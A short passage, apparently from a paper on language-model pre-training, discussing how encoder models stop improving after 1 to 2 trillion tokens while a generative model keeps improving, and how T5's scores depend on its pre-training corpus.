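Encoders may also gain less from a better final stage. Park and colleagues found that their encoders stopped improving on downstream tasks after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, while a text-generating model of similar size kept improving, even when they compared both after fine-tuning. They describe the schedule experiments as preliminary and give no scores for them. The result also concerns only the order of the text. T5 was fine-tuned for each task too, and its scores still differed by several points depending on its pre-training corpus.
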